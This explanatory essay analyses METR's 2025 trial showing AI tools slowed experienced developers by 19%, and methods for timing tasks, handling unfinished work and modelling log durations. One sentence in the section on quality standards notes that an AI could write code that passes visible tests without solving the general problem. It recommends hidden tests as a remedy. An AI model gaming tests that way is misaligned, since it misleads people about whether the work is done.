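The result reflects the AI tools available from February to June 2025, and most of the work took place in February and March. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, participant Ruben Bloom wrote that by July 2025 he found it much harder to believe that AI was still slowing him down, because the models had improved so much since February. The follow-up that METR (2026) began in August 2025 suggests that AI saves time, although METR considers its data unreliable.

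### How developers used AI, and where the time went

METR paid people to watch screen recordings and label what the developers were doing. In 16.4% of the labelled recordings of AI-allowed tasks, the developer never prompted a model. That figure doesn't count AI autocomplete as prompting, and developers used autocomplete on the vast majority of these tasks. Developers also used AI in 3 of 54 labelled recordings of AI-disallowed tasks, at least once apparently by accident.

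Both lapses make the two conditions more alike. Newman (2025) points out in *Not So Fast* that they could hide a speedup from AI but couldn't make it look like a slowdown. If anything, AI slowed these developers by slightly more than 19%.

The labels also show that developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information when AI was allowed. Instead they wrote prompts, waited for the model (about 4% of their time) and reviewed or cleaned up its output (about 9%). They were also idle for a somewhat larger share of the time. So AI took over some of the work, but dealing with the AI took more time than this saved.

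That breakdown rests on 74 usable recordings, totalling 84 hours. METR had the shorter recordings labelled first because labelling is slow and expensive. Newman reports that this left out many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns, so the percentages represent those tasks less well.

### Twenty-one possible explanations

Becker and colleagues had not expected a slowdown, so they examined 21 features of the trial that might have caused it. They used interviews, surveys, recordings and comparisons between subgroups, and sorted the features as follows.

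| Verdict | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| Probably contributed (5) | Too much optimism about AI; developers' familiarity with their projects; large, complex projects; unreliable AI output; unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked |
| Unclear (10) | Overuse of AI because of the experiment; unrepresentative tasks; tasks that grew when AI was allowed; free choice of task order; which developers agreed to take part; preferring ease to speed; poor first drafts of pull requests; below-average skill with AI tools; waiting for the AI; not getting the best out of the models |
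| Probably did not contribute (6) | An unfamiliar editor; cheating or not using AI; unfinished tasks; the way of measuring time; the choice of statistical estimator; outdated models |

Optimism is on the list because it helps explain how AI could slow developers down when they were free not to use it. They kept using it at least partly because they thought it was helping. If they had noticed that it was slowing them down, they would presumably have stopped.

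The evidence on reliability is more direct. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes Cursor generated. Three quarters said they read every line of AI code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded the attempt and wrote the code by hand.

METR judged it unlikely that an unfamiliar editor explained the slowdown. Some developers switched to Cursor from a program they had used for years, but those who used similar editors in both conditions were still slowed down by 24%.

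These conclusions are much less certain than the main result. The trial randomized which tasks allowed AI, but not who had experience with Cursor or which tasks were familiar, and these factors are correlated with others that nobody measured.

The subgroups are also small. If researchers split the tasks into two equal halves, each half gives a noisier estimate than the whole, and the difference between the halves has a standard error about twice that of the overall effect. To be statistically significant, the difference would have to be as large as the full width of the main result's confidence interval. For example, AI would have to add 2% to the time in one half and 39% in the other. Smaller differences could be real, but researchers couldn't distinguish them from chance with this trial's data.

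Searching through many subgroups can also turn up differences that aren't real. If AI worked equally well everywhere and researchers made 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. Becker and colleagues warn readers not to rely on any one of these findings. Four of the explanations deserve a closer look because they often come up in discussions of the trial.

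### Familiarity with the project

An expert who already knows which line to change gains little from a tool that helps find it. For the second half of the tasks, developers rated in advance how much experience they had with that type of task and how much documentation they would need. AI slowed them down more on tasks where they had a lot of experience and needed little documentation.

Their comments fit this pattern. One developer was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically, for example when someone saves a change) for the first time and estimated that AI had saved three hours. Another thought an agent could never beat the dedicated maintainer of a very specialised part of the code.

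METR calls this evidence moderate, which seems a little generous. Only half of the tasks have ratings, so the time ratios of two groups of equal size would have to differ by a factor of about 1.55 for the difference to be significant. The ratings also measure familiarity with a type of task, and everyone in the trial knew their own project well, so the trial can't compare familiar projects with unfamiliar ones. The paper acknowledges that applying the result to familiarity with a project is an analogy.

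The analogy is plausible, though. Google's engineers saved time with AI on a set exercise in code they had never seen, although they also used different tools. A direct test would give the same developers tasks in their own project and in someone else's, and randomise the use of AI in both.

### Tasks that grow

The list of tasks was fixed before random assignment, but developers could still decide how thoroughly to do each one. Suppose AI cuts a one-hour fix to 50 minutes, and the developer then spends 20 minutes on extra tests she would otherwise have skipped. The recorded time is 70 minutes, a 17% slowdown, even though she did the original work faster and the project gained some tests.

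Some developers said that AI had expanded their tasks. One said they would not have put so much effort into the project's Python tooling without it. The 47% increase in lines of code is also evidence of expansion. But developers who reported expanded tasks were slowed down less than those who didn't, the opposite of what we would expect if expansion contributed to the slowdown.

Newman asked the researchers about the extra code. They replied that line counts vary widely, sometimes because a program generates a huge file, and that one of the many measures they examined was likely to look odd by chance. When they read the pull requests, they noticed only a slight tendency towards more tests and comments.

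I wouldn't put much weight on the comparison between developers who said their tasks grew and those who didn't, because it relies on memory and small groups. The manual review is better evidence, but the reviewers weren't comparing two versions of the same task. Some of the extra time probably went into extra work, though that work may not have been worthwhile, since longer code can also mean duplication and needless features.

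### Choosing the order

Developers received their tasks in batches, already marked as AI-allowed or AI-disallowed, and chose the order themselves. METR had said in its recruitment text that it would randomise the order slightly, but it dropped this plan before the work began.

Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, considers this a serious flaw. How long a task takes depends on the tasks before it, because developers get practice and get tired. Recht argues that this interference makes it impossible to estimate the speedup precisely with this design.

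Tiredness can bias the comparison if developers schedule AI-allowed and AI-disallowed tasks differently, for instance by doing the AI-disallowed ones in the morning while they are fresh. If it affects both kinds of task equally often, it only adds noise.

Suppose AI has no effect, and a task takes 60 minutes when the developer is fresh and 72 when tired. The developer is fresh for 70% of the AI-disallowed tasks but only 40% of the AI-allowed ones. The AI-disallowed tasks then average 63.6 minutes and the AI-allowed ones 67.2, a false slowdown of about 6%. If tiredness added 19% to the time, it would produce the whole 19% slowdown only if developers did every AI-disallowed task fresh and every AI-allowed one tired.

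That seems unlikely, and no developer reported scheduling tasks this way. A smaller bias is possible, though, and it could matter because the interval starts at 2%. Learning can also carry over from one task to the next, as it can between set exercises. A future trial could reduce the scheduling problem with little effort by revealing the condition only when the developer starts a task.

### Practice with Cursor

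The most popular objection was that the developers didn't know how to use the tools. Although 93% had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, only 44% had used Cursor. Willison, a software engineer and blogger, concluded that the trial had mainly shown how steep the learning curve is. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also found this explanation fairly convincing in his round-up, *On METR's AI Coding RCT*.

Some of the data count against inexperience with Cursor as the explanation for the slowdown. Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. Excluding up to the first eight of each developer's AI-allowed tasks made little difference, although the slowdown should be smaller on later tasks if developers were learning quickly. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post, who had advised METR on the statistics, said that 14 of the 16 developers rated themselves average or better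 at Cursor by the end. The experts who forecast the result expected a substantial speedup even though they had been told that only 25% of the developers had used Cursor.

Critics' favorite finding came from a breakdown by hours of experience with Cursor. Up to 50 hours, more practice didn't seem to help, but the one developer with more than 50 hours appeared to be about 25% faster with AI. Willison and The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* both cited this developer in support of the learning curve, although the latter warned that a sample of one isn't very representative.

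After the paper appeared, a second developer corrected a survey answer, telling METR that they had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed this developer down. With both developers in the group, the estimate falls from about 25% faster to about zero. This correction removed the best evidence for the learning curve. The main result didn't change, because it doesn't depend on developers' reported experience.

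After the correction, two people are still too few to show that practice is useless, just as one was too few to show that it helps. Results from a larger group of experienced users would also be hard to interpret. They may have taken up Cursor because it suited their work, or they may have become worse at programming without AI, which would make AI look more helpful even if they were no faster than before.

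Results for individual developers are just as fragile. AI seemed to slow down 12 of the 16 and speed up the other four. The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025) reports that one of the four, Quentin Anthony, took 38% less time with AI, the best result in the trial. He thinks others did worse because they treated language models as a solution to every problem. He may be right, but the best of 16 noisy estimates will look impressive even if AI affects every developer equally.

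These estimates are very uncertain. Bloom's own interval ran from 40% less time with AI to 200% more, or three times as long. One of the researchers replied to him that the effects for individual developers were "so, so noisy".

### What participants and critics said about the set-up

Recht also objects to calling the study a randomised controlled trial, arguing that it has no control group and that all 16 people worked under both conditions. But the trial randomised tasks, and the tasks where AI was disallowed are the controls. Burckhardt, one of the participants, defends the design on these grounds in *Using AI in the development of stdlib*.

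Recht also complains that METR's statistical model assumes AI has the same effect on everyone. That assumption is surely false, but random assignment still allows an estimate of the average effect, weighted towards the developers who contributed the most tasks. Recht would have preferred to simply compare average times, which gives a larger slowdown of 34%.

He also asked METR to release the data. METR has published them, and *Effect of AI on programming productivity* (Reinhart, 2025) offers them to statistics students as an exercise. The file lists each task's developer, condition, forecasts and actual times, so anyone can check the result with a different statistical model.

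Some readers suspected that hourly pay had tempted developers to sit back and let the AI work slowly. Pay was the same in both conditions, so it would matter only if AI gave people more opportunities to dawdle. It may have, since recordings showed somewhat more idle time when AI was allowed. Bloom says that in his ordinary work he often looked at social media while a prompt was running and stayed there long after it had finished, but that he was more conscientious during the trial. If people also drift away from their work when they aren't paid by the hour, the lost time is a real drawback of using AI.

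The participants disagree about which tasks ended up on the lists. Bloom left out work that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI, as well as large, open-ended projects, where he thought AI might have helped more. Burckhardt suspects that developers with more AI experience may have picked tasks that suited an agent, which would have favoured AI. Neither kind of choice biases the comparison between the tasks on the lists, but both limit how far it applies to the rest of a developer's work.

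Burckhardt wrote small scripts faster because the agent supplied the syntax of a tool he rarely used. It also wrote one rule for checking the project's code almost perfectly on the first attempt. On another rule it made no progress, and he kept asking it to fix the bug when he should have started again. He admits he was overeager to use AI, partly because he wanted to learn Cursor. At the end he estimated that AI had sped him up by 20% to 30%, but he now accepts that it may have helped less than he thought, or even slowed him down.

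His main criticism is that recording the screen and tracking time for one task at a time kept him watching the agent when he could have been doing something else. He has since switched to Claude Code, which he leaves to work in the background while he reviews a colleague's code or attends a meeting. METR's rules let developers work on several tasks at once, and some did, but the recordings may well have discouraged it. This probably made little difference with the agents of early 2025, which needed frequent correction, but a trial that keeps developers at their screens would miss much of the benefit of agents that can work alone for an hour.

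## Measuring how long a task took

A developer might start a bug fix on Monday, wait two days for a colleague's review and then spend ten minutes on corrections. The fix took three days by the calendar, but perhaps two hours of work. Elapsed time runs from start to finish, while active time includes only the minutes the developer spends on the task. AI can change the two by different amounts, since an agent may reduce typing but add waiting, so researchers need to choose a definition before the trial and explain it to participants. The studies that Wittig and colleagues reviewed defined task time so differently that readers can usually compare only whether AI helped, not by how much.

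### When the clock runs

Becker and colleagues asked developers to report only active time. Under the written instructions, two and a half hours of work spread over a week counted as two and a half hours, and a three-day wait for a reviewer followed by 20 minutes of changes counted as 20 minutes.

The clock should start when the developer first reads the task. Suppose a developer thinks about a bug report for 10 minutes and then edits code for 50. With AI, she pastes the report straight into a chat and finishes 50 minutes later. A clock that starts at the first edit or prompt shows 50 minutes both times and misses the 10 minutes she saved.

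Waiting for the AI is harder to classify. It should count if the developer just watches the screen, but not if she does other useful work. In the recordings that METR labelled, waiting took up about 4% of the time on AI-allowed tasks. If that share holds for all AI-allowed tasks, leaving it out would lower the measured slowdown from 19% to about 14%.

An automatic clock can badly overstate how long a task took if participants can't pause it during breaks. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) had developers add features to a Java web application at home in late 2024. The clock started when participants got access to the code and stopped when they submitted their solution. But 73 of the 151 participants said they hadn't finished in one sitting, which made their timestamps nearly useless. Borg and colleagues emailed them, along with anyone whose recorded time exceeded eight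 hours, and replaced 67 of the recorded times with the participants' own estimates to the nearest half hour. The longest estimate was 15 hours, so they discarded 11 remaining recorded times of over 16 hours.

Someone also has to decide when the task is finished. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) tested an AI design tool made by their employer, Figma. A moderator stopped the timer only after checking that the participant's design matched a reference image. This prevents participants from claiming to be finished too early, but including the checking time moves the time ratio towards 1. If a task takes 10 minutes by hand and 8 with AI, adding a two-minute check to both changes the ratio from 0.80 to 0.83.

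In METR's trial, most tasks counted as finished when the code was ready to merge into the project. Corrections after review averaged 15 minutes on AI-allowed tasks and 9 on AI-disallowed ones, a difference that could easily be chance. But 27 tasks had not been reviewed by the end of the trial. For these, Becker and colleagues filled in the average correction time for each condition, then tested two extreme assumptions. The slowdown would have been 23% if every unreviewed AI-allowed task had needed an hour of corrections and every unreviewed AI-disallowed task none, and 14% if the reverse were true, so the missing reviews can't explain the result. (The paper prints these two figures in the opposite order, which must be a mistake, because adding time to AI-allowed tasks can't shrink the slowdown.)

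None of these times include the reviewer's work. If AI lets a developer finish 20 minutes sooner but a colleague needs 20 minutes more to check the code, the measured time falls even though the two people together spend as long as before.

### Self-reports, recordings and logs

The simplest way to measure active time is to ask developers for it after each task. People forget and round, but these errors bias the ratio of task times with and without AI only if they differ between the two conditions. If everyone leaves out a fifth of their time in both conditions, the ratio doesn't change. To produce a false 19% slowdown, developers would have had to leave out 16% of their time on AI-disallowed tasks and nothing on AI-allowed ones.

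Becker and colleagues checked the self-reported times by repeating the analysis with the lengths of the screen recordings. On the same set of tasks, AI added 24% to task time according to the self-reports and 25% according to the recordings. The check isn't fully independent, since developers could have looked up the length of a recording before reporting their time. But the developers believed AI was making them faster, so if that belief biased their reports, it would more likely have hidden a slowdown than created one.

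Recorded and reported times agreed closely on average but could differ on individual tasks. When METR analysed what developers were doing in the recordings, it excluded any task where the two times differed by more than 20%. Developers often didn't record small changes after a review, so the recordings miss some work. The recordings also include any break during which the developer left the recorder running.

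Logs from the editor or the operating system require no effort from participants, but researchers have to guess what the activity means. *Mind the Gap* (2020) describes software that detected when developers were inactive and sorted their applications into types of work. The software would have counted reading email in Emacs, a text editor that can also handle mail, as coding.

Inactivity is a less reliable sign that a developer has stopped working when they use AI. Suppose time-tracking software stops counting after five minutes without a keystroke. A developer who types code by hand rarely pauses that long, but if one spends 15 minutes reading an agent's changes, the software leaves out 10 of those minutes. The log then understates the time spent with AI and makes the tool look better than it is.

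Logs therefore need to be checked against another source. *Using Logs Data to Identify When Software Engineers Experience Flow* (2023), a Google study, compared its log-based measure of focused work with diaries that engineers kept for a day or two. *What's in a Proof?* (2025), a study of experts writing machine-checked proofs, compared more than 18,000 logged events with screen recordings. When Epoch AI studied the work on OpenAI's Codex, it used the times of saved changes to infer on which days each contributor had worked on a pull request, then spread the pull request's working hours evenly over those days. It acknowledges that it had no true times to check these estimates against.

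For most trials, self-reports made straight after each task, with recordings of a random sample, seem the best compromise.

### Reporting a time and judging a speedup

The developers in METR's trial reported their times reasonably well but were badly wrong about the effect of AI. A developer can report a duration from memory alone, but to judge a speedup she also has to imagine how long the task would have taken under the other condition.

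The developers' forecasts before the random assignment implied that AI would cut their time by 24%. At the end of the trial, METR asked each developer for one overall figure, where 2 meant AI had made them twice as fast and 0.5 meant half as fast. Their answers implied that AI had cut their time by 20%.

| | Change in time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less |
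| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' belief after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

The developers' final estimate differed from the measured result by 39 percentage points. AI-allowed tasks took about one and a half times as long as they would have if the developers had been right. The experts were even further off, although METR offered to pay them for accuracy.

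The same developers predicted fairly well which tasks would be long (their forecasts had correlations of about 0.6 with the actual times). AI did not slow them down on tasks where they had forecast a saving of at least a third, and it slowed them down most where they had expected the least benefit. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reports a similar pattern in METR's second trial. AI saved an estimated 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a large benefit, compared with 6% overall. Both patterns come from subgroups and are uncertain, but they suggest that developers can tell which tasks AI helps with most, even though they misjudge how much it helps.

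One possible reason is that people mistake ease for speed. One developer in METR's trial said that work with AI "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. They may have had good reasons, but their continued use is not evidence that it saved them time.

It's unclear how well the 39-point gap generalizes. As of May 2026, METR knew of no other study that had both asked developers about AI's effect and measured it experimentally with the same people. Wittig and colleagues found that studies based on perceptions reported benefits more often than studies based on objective measures. But the two groups of studies also differed in their people, tools and tasks, so wishful thinking may not explain the difference.

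Survey wording can also make answers ambiguous. As Wittig and colleagues point out, a developer who disagrees that AI improves her productivity may mean that it has no effect or that it slows her down. A trial should instead ask developers after each task, in both conditions, how many minutes it took, and leave the comparison to the researchers.

### Unfinished tasks

Some tasks have no finishing time because the developer gives up or reaches a time limit. These tend to be the longer tasks, so how researchers handle them can change the result.

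Suppose two equally skilled groups attempt the same five tasks, one group with AI and one without. AI cuts the time for every task by 20%, but everyone has to stop after 70 minutes.

| | Without AI | With AI | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes each task would take | 30, 40, 50, 80, 100 | 24, 32, 40, 64, 80 | |
| True average | 60 | 48 | 0.80 |
| Average of finished tasks only | 40 | 40 | 1.00 |
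| Average with unfinished tasks scored as 70 | 52 | 46 | 0.88 |
| Median | 50 | 40 | 0.80 |

Dropping the unfinished tasks makes the 20% saving disappear. The AI group finished the fourth task within the 70-minute limit, and its 64 minutes raise that group's average, while the other group's 80-minute attempt is left out. Counting each unfinished task as 70 minutes is better, but it still shrinks the measured saving to 12%, because those tasks needed 80 and 100 minutes. That average does correctly measure something narrower, which is how much of a 70-minute session the tasks use up.

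Dropping failures can also exaggerate the time saved. If AI leaves more people stuck on hard tasks, this removes more long times from the AI group. Figma's estimate of about 20% less time covers only participants who completed the tasks, so it could be too high or too low.

Sometimes nobody in the control group solves the whole task correctly, so average times for complete solutions can't be compared. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) describes an experiment with a 25-minute limit in which ten participants solved all their subtasks correctly, and all ten had used AI. The difference in completion is still evidence that AI helped.

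Survival analysis is a set of methods for studying durations that are only partly known. Medical researchers developed it for patients who are still alive when a trial ends. If a developer stops after 70 minutes with the task unfinished, researchers know only that it would have taken longer than 70 minutes. Statisticians call such a time right-censored. *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (2020) treats failed attempts to reproduce published research the same way, as attempts that might have succeeded with more effort.

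The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) introduces three standard tools. The Kaplan-Meier curve shows the share of tasks still unfinished at each moment. In the example, the share without AI falls to 80% after 30 minutes, 60% after 40 and 40% after 50, and then stays there until the limit. The curve crosses 50% at 50 minutes, which is the median. With AI it crosses at 40 minutes, so the ratio of the medians is the correct 0.80. (The medians give exactly the right answer here because AI saves the same proportion on every task.)

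The curve is more useful when people stop at different times. Suppose the developer with the 100-minute task has to leave after 45 minutes. She counts as still working until then, so the curve still falls to 80% and then 60%. Two people remain, and when one finishes at 50 minutes, the curve halves to 30%. Excluding her data entirely would have given 25%. The true share of tasks unfinished after 50 minutes is 40%, so the curve is closer, though with five tasks neither figure is reliable.

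The log-rank test compares two such curves. Each time someone finishes, it compares each group's expected chance of having the next finisher, based on its share of the people still working, with which group the finisher was actually in. If the AI group consistently has more finishers than expected, the difference between the curves is unlikely to be due to chance.

The Cox model estimates how much AI changes the hazard, which here is the rate at which people still working on a task finish it. It can also adjust for factors such as experience. A hazard ratio doesn't by itself show how much time AI saves, because that also depends on how the hazard changes during the task. If AI raises the hazard by half, tasks take 33% less time when the hazard is constant, but only 18% less when it grows in proportion to the time already spent. Researchers who want a ratio of task times can estimate it directly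 with an accelerated failure-time model, which still handles unfinished tasks.

All these methods normally assume that people who stop early would otherwise have progressed like those who kept working. That's reasonable when a fixed time limit or a fire alarm stops them, but not when they quit because they are hopelessly stuck or because they aren't allowed to use AI.

METR's first trial had no time limit, but developers still didn't get to 13 of their assigned tasks and deliberately dropped another 24, including 11 that proved too hard. Developers who got to all their assigned tasks still had a slowdown of 21%, so these omissions probably didn't cause the result. Survival analysis could use the minutes developers spent on the 11 hard tasks before giving up.

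### Finished to what standard?

Task times are comparable only if the finished work meets the same standard, because a developer can also finish sooner by doing worse work. Suppose a feature takes 60 minutes by hand, including documentation and tests. With an agent, the code works after 40 minutes, but the developer needs another 25 to add the missing tests and fix the style. AI saves a third of the time if timing stops when the code works, but adds 8% if timing continues until the feature meets the same standard as the handmade one.

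This was a realistic problem with the agents of early 2025. Becker and colleagues report preliminary evidence that agents working alone could often implement the core of tasks from the trial's projects, but typically left out documentation or important tests, or broke style rules. Newer agents are far more capable, but quality can still differ between conditions. Some developers in METR's second trial told METR that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, depended on whether they could use AI.

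The easiest remedy is an automatic test suite that everyone's code has to pass. It applies the same standard whether or not the developer used AI. But it checks only what its writers thought to test, and a program can pass while being unreadable or slow. If participants can see the tests, they or their AI may also write code that passes without solving the general problem. A second, hidden set of tests reduces this risk.

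A human reviewer can also judge whether the code is clear and fits the rest of the project. METR's trial relied on such reviews, and all its developers said they submitted only high-quality pull requests. But reviewers differ in strictness, and those who know AI wrote the code may read it more suspiciously, or approve it with little checking because they expect it to work.

In blind grading, graders don't know whether the developer used AI. Several graders can score each solution against a fixed list, and researchers can check how well they agree. Blind grading is expensive, and graders may recognise AI code by its style, so it helps to ask them to guess the condition and check whether they do better than chance. Researchers also can't tell from a grade how many minutes a defect is worth. They can solve this by setting a passing grade in advance and sending weaker solutions back with the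 clock running, though this requires graders who answer quickly.

Excluding failed solutions has the same problem as dropping unfinished tasks, because AI may change who passes. It's better to treat a failed solution as unfinished at the moment of submission, or at least to report how many solutions failed in each group.

Borg and colleagues measured quality in another way, by having new developers extend the code without AI after a first group had added a feature. They randomly assigned the new developers code written with or without AI. The second group took about equally long with either, and the quality of the final code was similar. This is a good test for problems that usually appear only later, but with 75 developers it could reliably detect only fairly large differences, and it covered only code that had passed the acceptance tests. In the first phase, the median time was 30.7% lower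 with AI, but that figure is weaker evidence because the researchers gave AI to people who already liked working with it.

### Several agents at once

Researchers can no longer assume that a developer works on one task at a time. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) quotes a developer who reorganised their work around the time spent waiting for the AI: "I used to only do one thing at a time." *ParallelPilot* (2026) uses the term "parallel AI coding" for running several independent agent sessions at once.

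Suppose a developer has two tasks that would each take 40 minutes by hand. With agents, her morning looks like this:

- 9:00 to 9:10: she writes instructions for task A, and the first agent starts.
- 9:10 to 9:20: she writes instructions for task B, and the second agent starts.
- 9:20 to 9:40: both agents work, and she waits.
- 9:40 to 9:55: she reviews and finishes task A.
- 9:55 to 10:10: she reviews and finishes task B.

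| Measure | By hand | With agents | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average elapsed time | 40 min | 57.5 min | 1.44 |
| Average active time | 40 min | 25 min | 0.63 |
| Time per finished task | 40 min | 35 min | 0.88 |

Elapsed time is 55 minutes for task A and 60 for task B, so AI seems to add 44%. But this counts the 45 minutes from 9:10 to 9:55 toward both tasks. Active time is 25 minutes per task, which suggests a saving of 38%. Time per finished task is 35 minutes (the 70-minute session divided by two), which gives a saving of 12%.

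Active time is the better measure if she spends the 20 minutes in the middle answering email she would have had to answer anyway. If she spends them watching the agents, she can't use that time for other work, so time per finished task is the right measure. Elapsed time matters mainly to someone waiting for one particular fix.

Developers may not be able to report active time accurately when they work on other things while agents run. Some participants in METR's second trial said that they often did unrelated work while an agent was running, which made it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR considers times unreliable when they come from developers who ran several agents at once. The 14 regular users of parallel agents interviewed for *ParallelPilot* also described coordinating and monitoring the sessions as a burden. Time spent on this work, such as checking which of five agents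 needs help, doesn't clearly belong to any one task.

One alternative is to estimate active time from the agents' transcripts. In its study of its own staff, METR (2026) divided the day into 10-minute windows and counted each window once if the person typed at least one message in it, however many agents were running. To estimate the time for a single session, METR split each window equally between the sessions the person used in it. In the example above, the method would correctly give 50 minutes if the developer typed something in every window in which she worked. If she reviewed the code without typing, it would give only 20.

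The staff member who ran the most agents, an average of 2.3 at a time, also had by far the largest estimated time saving, a factor of 11.6. The other six averaged 1.05 to 1.5 agents and had factors of 2.1 to 6.3. A comparison of seven people can't show that running more agents caused the difference, and some of the extra work may have had little value. But METR concludes that trials in which developers do one task at a time may understate what AI can do.

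Parallel work also undermines the random assignment of individual tasks. Suppose AI is allowed on task A but not on task B, and the developer does B by hand while an agent works on A. If the agent's interruptions lengthen B from 40 minutes to 50, the AI-disallowed time goes up and the tool looks better than it is. More careful time records wouldn't help, because B did take 50 minutes.

Researchers can avoid most of this by randomising days instead of tasks. Developers list their tasks in advance, a coin flip determines whether AI is allowed for the whole day, and researchers divide the hours worked by the number of listed tasks finished, with some adjustment for task size. Developers can then run as many agents as they like on AI-allowed days. The estimate is less precise, since a developer who finishes 20 tasks in a five-day week provides five coin flips instead of 20. Researchers also need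 a rule for agents that are still running at the end of the day, because otherwise a developer may start an AI-disallowed day with code that an agent wrote overnight.

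## Modelling task durations: logarithms, covariates and mixed effects

Researchers have to turn a trial's task times into a time ratio and an interval. In METR's first trial, the raw averages give a slowdown of 34%, but Becker and colleagues report 19%, because they took logarithms of the times and adjusted for the developers' forecasts.

### Why analysts use log time

Task times are usually skewed, with many short ones and a few very long ones, because a task can last for days but can't take less than zero minutes. Causes of delay also tend to multiply a task's duration rather than add a fixed amount to it. If unfamiliar code doubles the time for a fix and a slow test suite doubles it again, a 30-minute job takes two hours.

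The engineers in Google's trial took 104 minutes on average. Paradis and colleagues also give the mean of the log times, 4.46, which converts back to exp(4.46), or about 86 minutes. This is a typical time, close to the median when the log times are roughly symmetric. The ordinary average is 18 minutes higher because the slowest engineers pull it up.

Logs are also useful because AI is likely to change task times proportionally. If a tool saves a fifth of the time on both short and long tasks, a model of log time can describe that effect with a single coefficient.

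To convert a coefficient b into a time ratio, take exp(b). The percentage change in time is exp(b) − 1.

| Coefficient b | Time ratio, exp(b) | Change in time |
|---|---|---|
| −0.693 | 0.50 | 50% less |
| −0.24 (Google, adjusted) | 0.79 | 21% less |
| −0.10 | 0.905 | 9.5% less |
| 0.10 | 1.105 | 10.5% more |
| 0.174 (METR, first trial) | 1.19 | 19% more |
| 0.693 | 2.00 | 100% more |

When an effect is small, its coefficient in a model of log time is close to the percentage change in time, but the two diverge as the effect grows. Each end of an interval converts to a percentage in the same way, which makes the interval asymmetric around the estimate. For the ten returning developers in its second trial, METR estimated 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The ends are 20 and 27 percentage points from the estimate, but both are 0.28 from it in log time.

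Converting a coefficient with exp is correct only if the model used natural logarithms. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), 20 students read Java code with and without a chatbot, and pressed a button whenever a small motor on their arm or shoulder vibrated. Slower presses indicate a heavier mental load. The analysis used base-2 logarithms and gave a coefficient of 0.1536 for AI. Since 2 to the power of 0.1536 is about 1.112, presses were 11.2% slower with AI. Using exp would give 16.6%.

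### Typical time and average time

In a model of log time, the AI coefficient b describes the change in the typical task's duration. It also gives the change in the average, but only if AI leaves the spread of the log times unchanged. The spread could widen if an agent finishes most tasks quickly but occasionally takes up hours of the developer's time. Suppose b is −0.1, and log times have a standard deviation of 0.7 without AI and 0.9 with it. If log times are normally distributed, the median time falls by about 10% but the mean rises by about 6%.

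If log times are normally distributed, the times are log-normal, and their mean is the median multiplied by exp(s²/2), where s is the standard deviation of log time.

| | Without AI | With AI | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of log time | 0.7 | 0.9 | |
| Typical time | 60.0 min | 54.3 min | 0.90 |
| Average time | 76.7 min | 81.4 min | 1.06 |

The typical task takes about 10% less time with AI, but the mean time per task is about 6% higher. Both figures are correct, but total hours depend on the mean. A hundred such tasks would take about 128 hours without AI and 136 with it, so a manager who pays by the hour would spend more by allowing AI. If AI instead narrows the spread of task durations, the log coefficient understates the saving in total hours.

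Becker and colleagues define the effect of AI as a ratio of average times but calculate it as exp(b). They state that the two agree provided that the errors (the part of log time the regression doesn't explain) are independent of the AI condition and of the forecast. Readers can check this roughly if a paper gives the spread in each condition. Recht said the only summary he would be happy with was the mean and standard deviation of the times in each condition, which would allow this check.

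### METR's regression

Becker and colleagues fitted this model:

log(T) = a + b × AI + d × log(forecast without AI) + error

T is the time a task took, and AI is 1 if developers could use AI on it and 0 if they couldn't. The forecast is how long the developer expected the task to take without AI. The coefficient d describes how actual times grow with forecasts. If d is 1, a task with twice the forecast takes twice as long on average. If d is 0.8, it takes 1.74 times as long. The result of interest is b, the difference in log time between AI-allowed and AI-disallowed tasks with the same forecast.

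A coin flip makes the comparison fair even without the forecast, but tasks differ greatly in size, which makes the effect of AI harder to detect. If the correlation of about 0.6 between forecasts and actual times also holds in logs, forecasts explain 36% of the variance, and adjusting for them reduces the standard deviation to 80% of the original. A trial without forecasts would then need 56% more tasks to be equally precise.

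Including the forecasts in the model may have made the slowdown statistically significant. The published interval, from 2% to 39% more time, implies a standard error of about 0.079 in log time. Without the forecasts, the standard error would have been about 0.099, and the interval around the same estimate would have run from 2% less time to 44% more.

Developers have to forecast how long a task will take before it is randomly assigned to allow or disallow AI. Suppose AI has no effect, but developers believe it saves a quarter of the time. If they made a single forecast after learning the condition, they would forecast 60 minutes for a one-hour task without AI and 45 minutes with it. The regression would then compare AI-allowed tasks that need an hour with AI-disallowed tasks that need 45 minutes, because both have the same forecast, and it would find a false slowdown of 33%. Any covariate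 that the assignment can change carries this risk.

The forecasts also explain most of the gap between 34% and 19%. By chance, the AI-allowed tasks had an average forecast of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the AI-disallowed tasks (p = 0.28). If actual times grow in proportion to forecasts, harder tasks alone would make the AI-allowed average about 9% higher. Multiplying 1.19 by 1.09 gives 1.30, and the raw ratio is 1.34. The remainder probably arises because long tasks count for more in an average of minutes than in an average of logs.

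Becker and colleagues also tried regressions that left out the forecast, replaced it with the forecast for working with AI, or gave each developer a separate baseline. All gave similar results, so the slowdown doesn't depend on their particular regression.

### Choosing what to adjust for

A covariate makes an estimate more precise only if it predicts the outcome well. In Google's trial, the regression behind the preferred estimate of 21% explained only about a tenth of the variation in log time. An earlier version adjusted only for knowledge of the language and the type of task. Between that version and the preferred one, the standard error stayed at 0.14, to two decimals, while the coefficient moved from −0.30 to −0.24. The result therefore lost its statistical significance because the estimate shrank.

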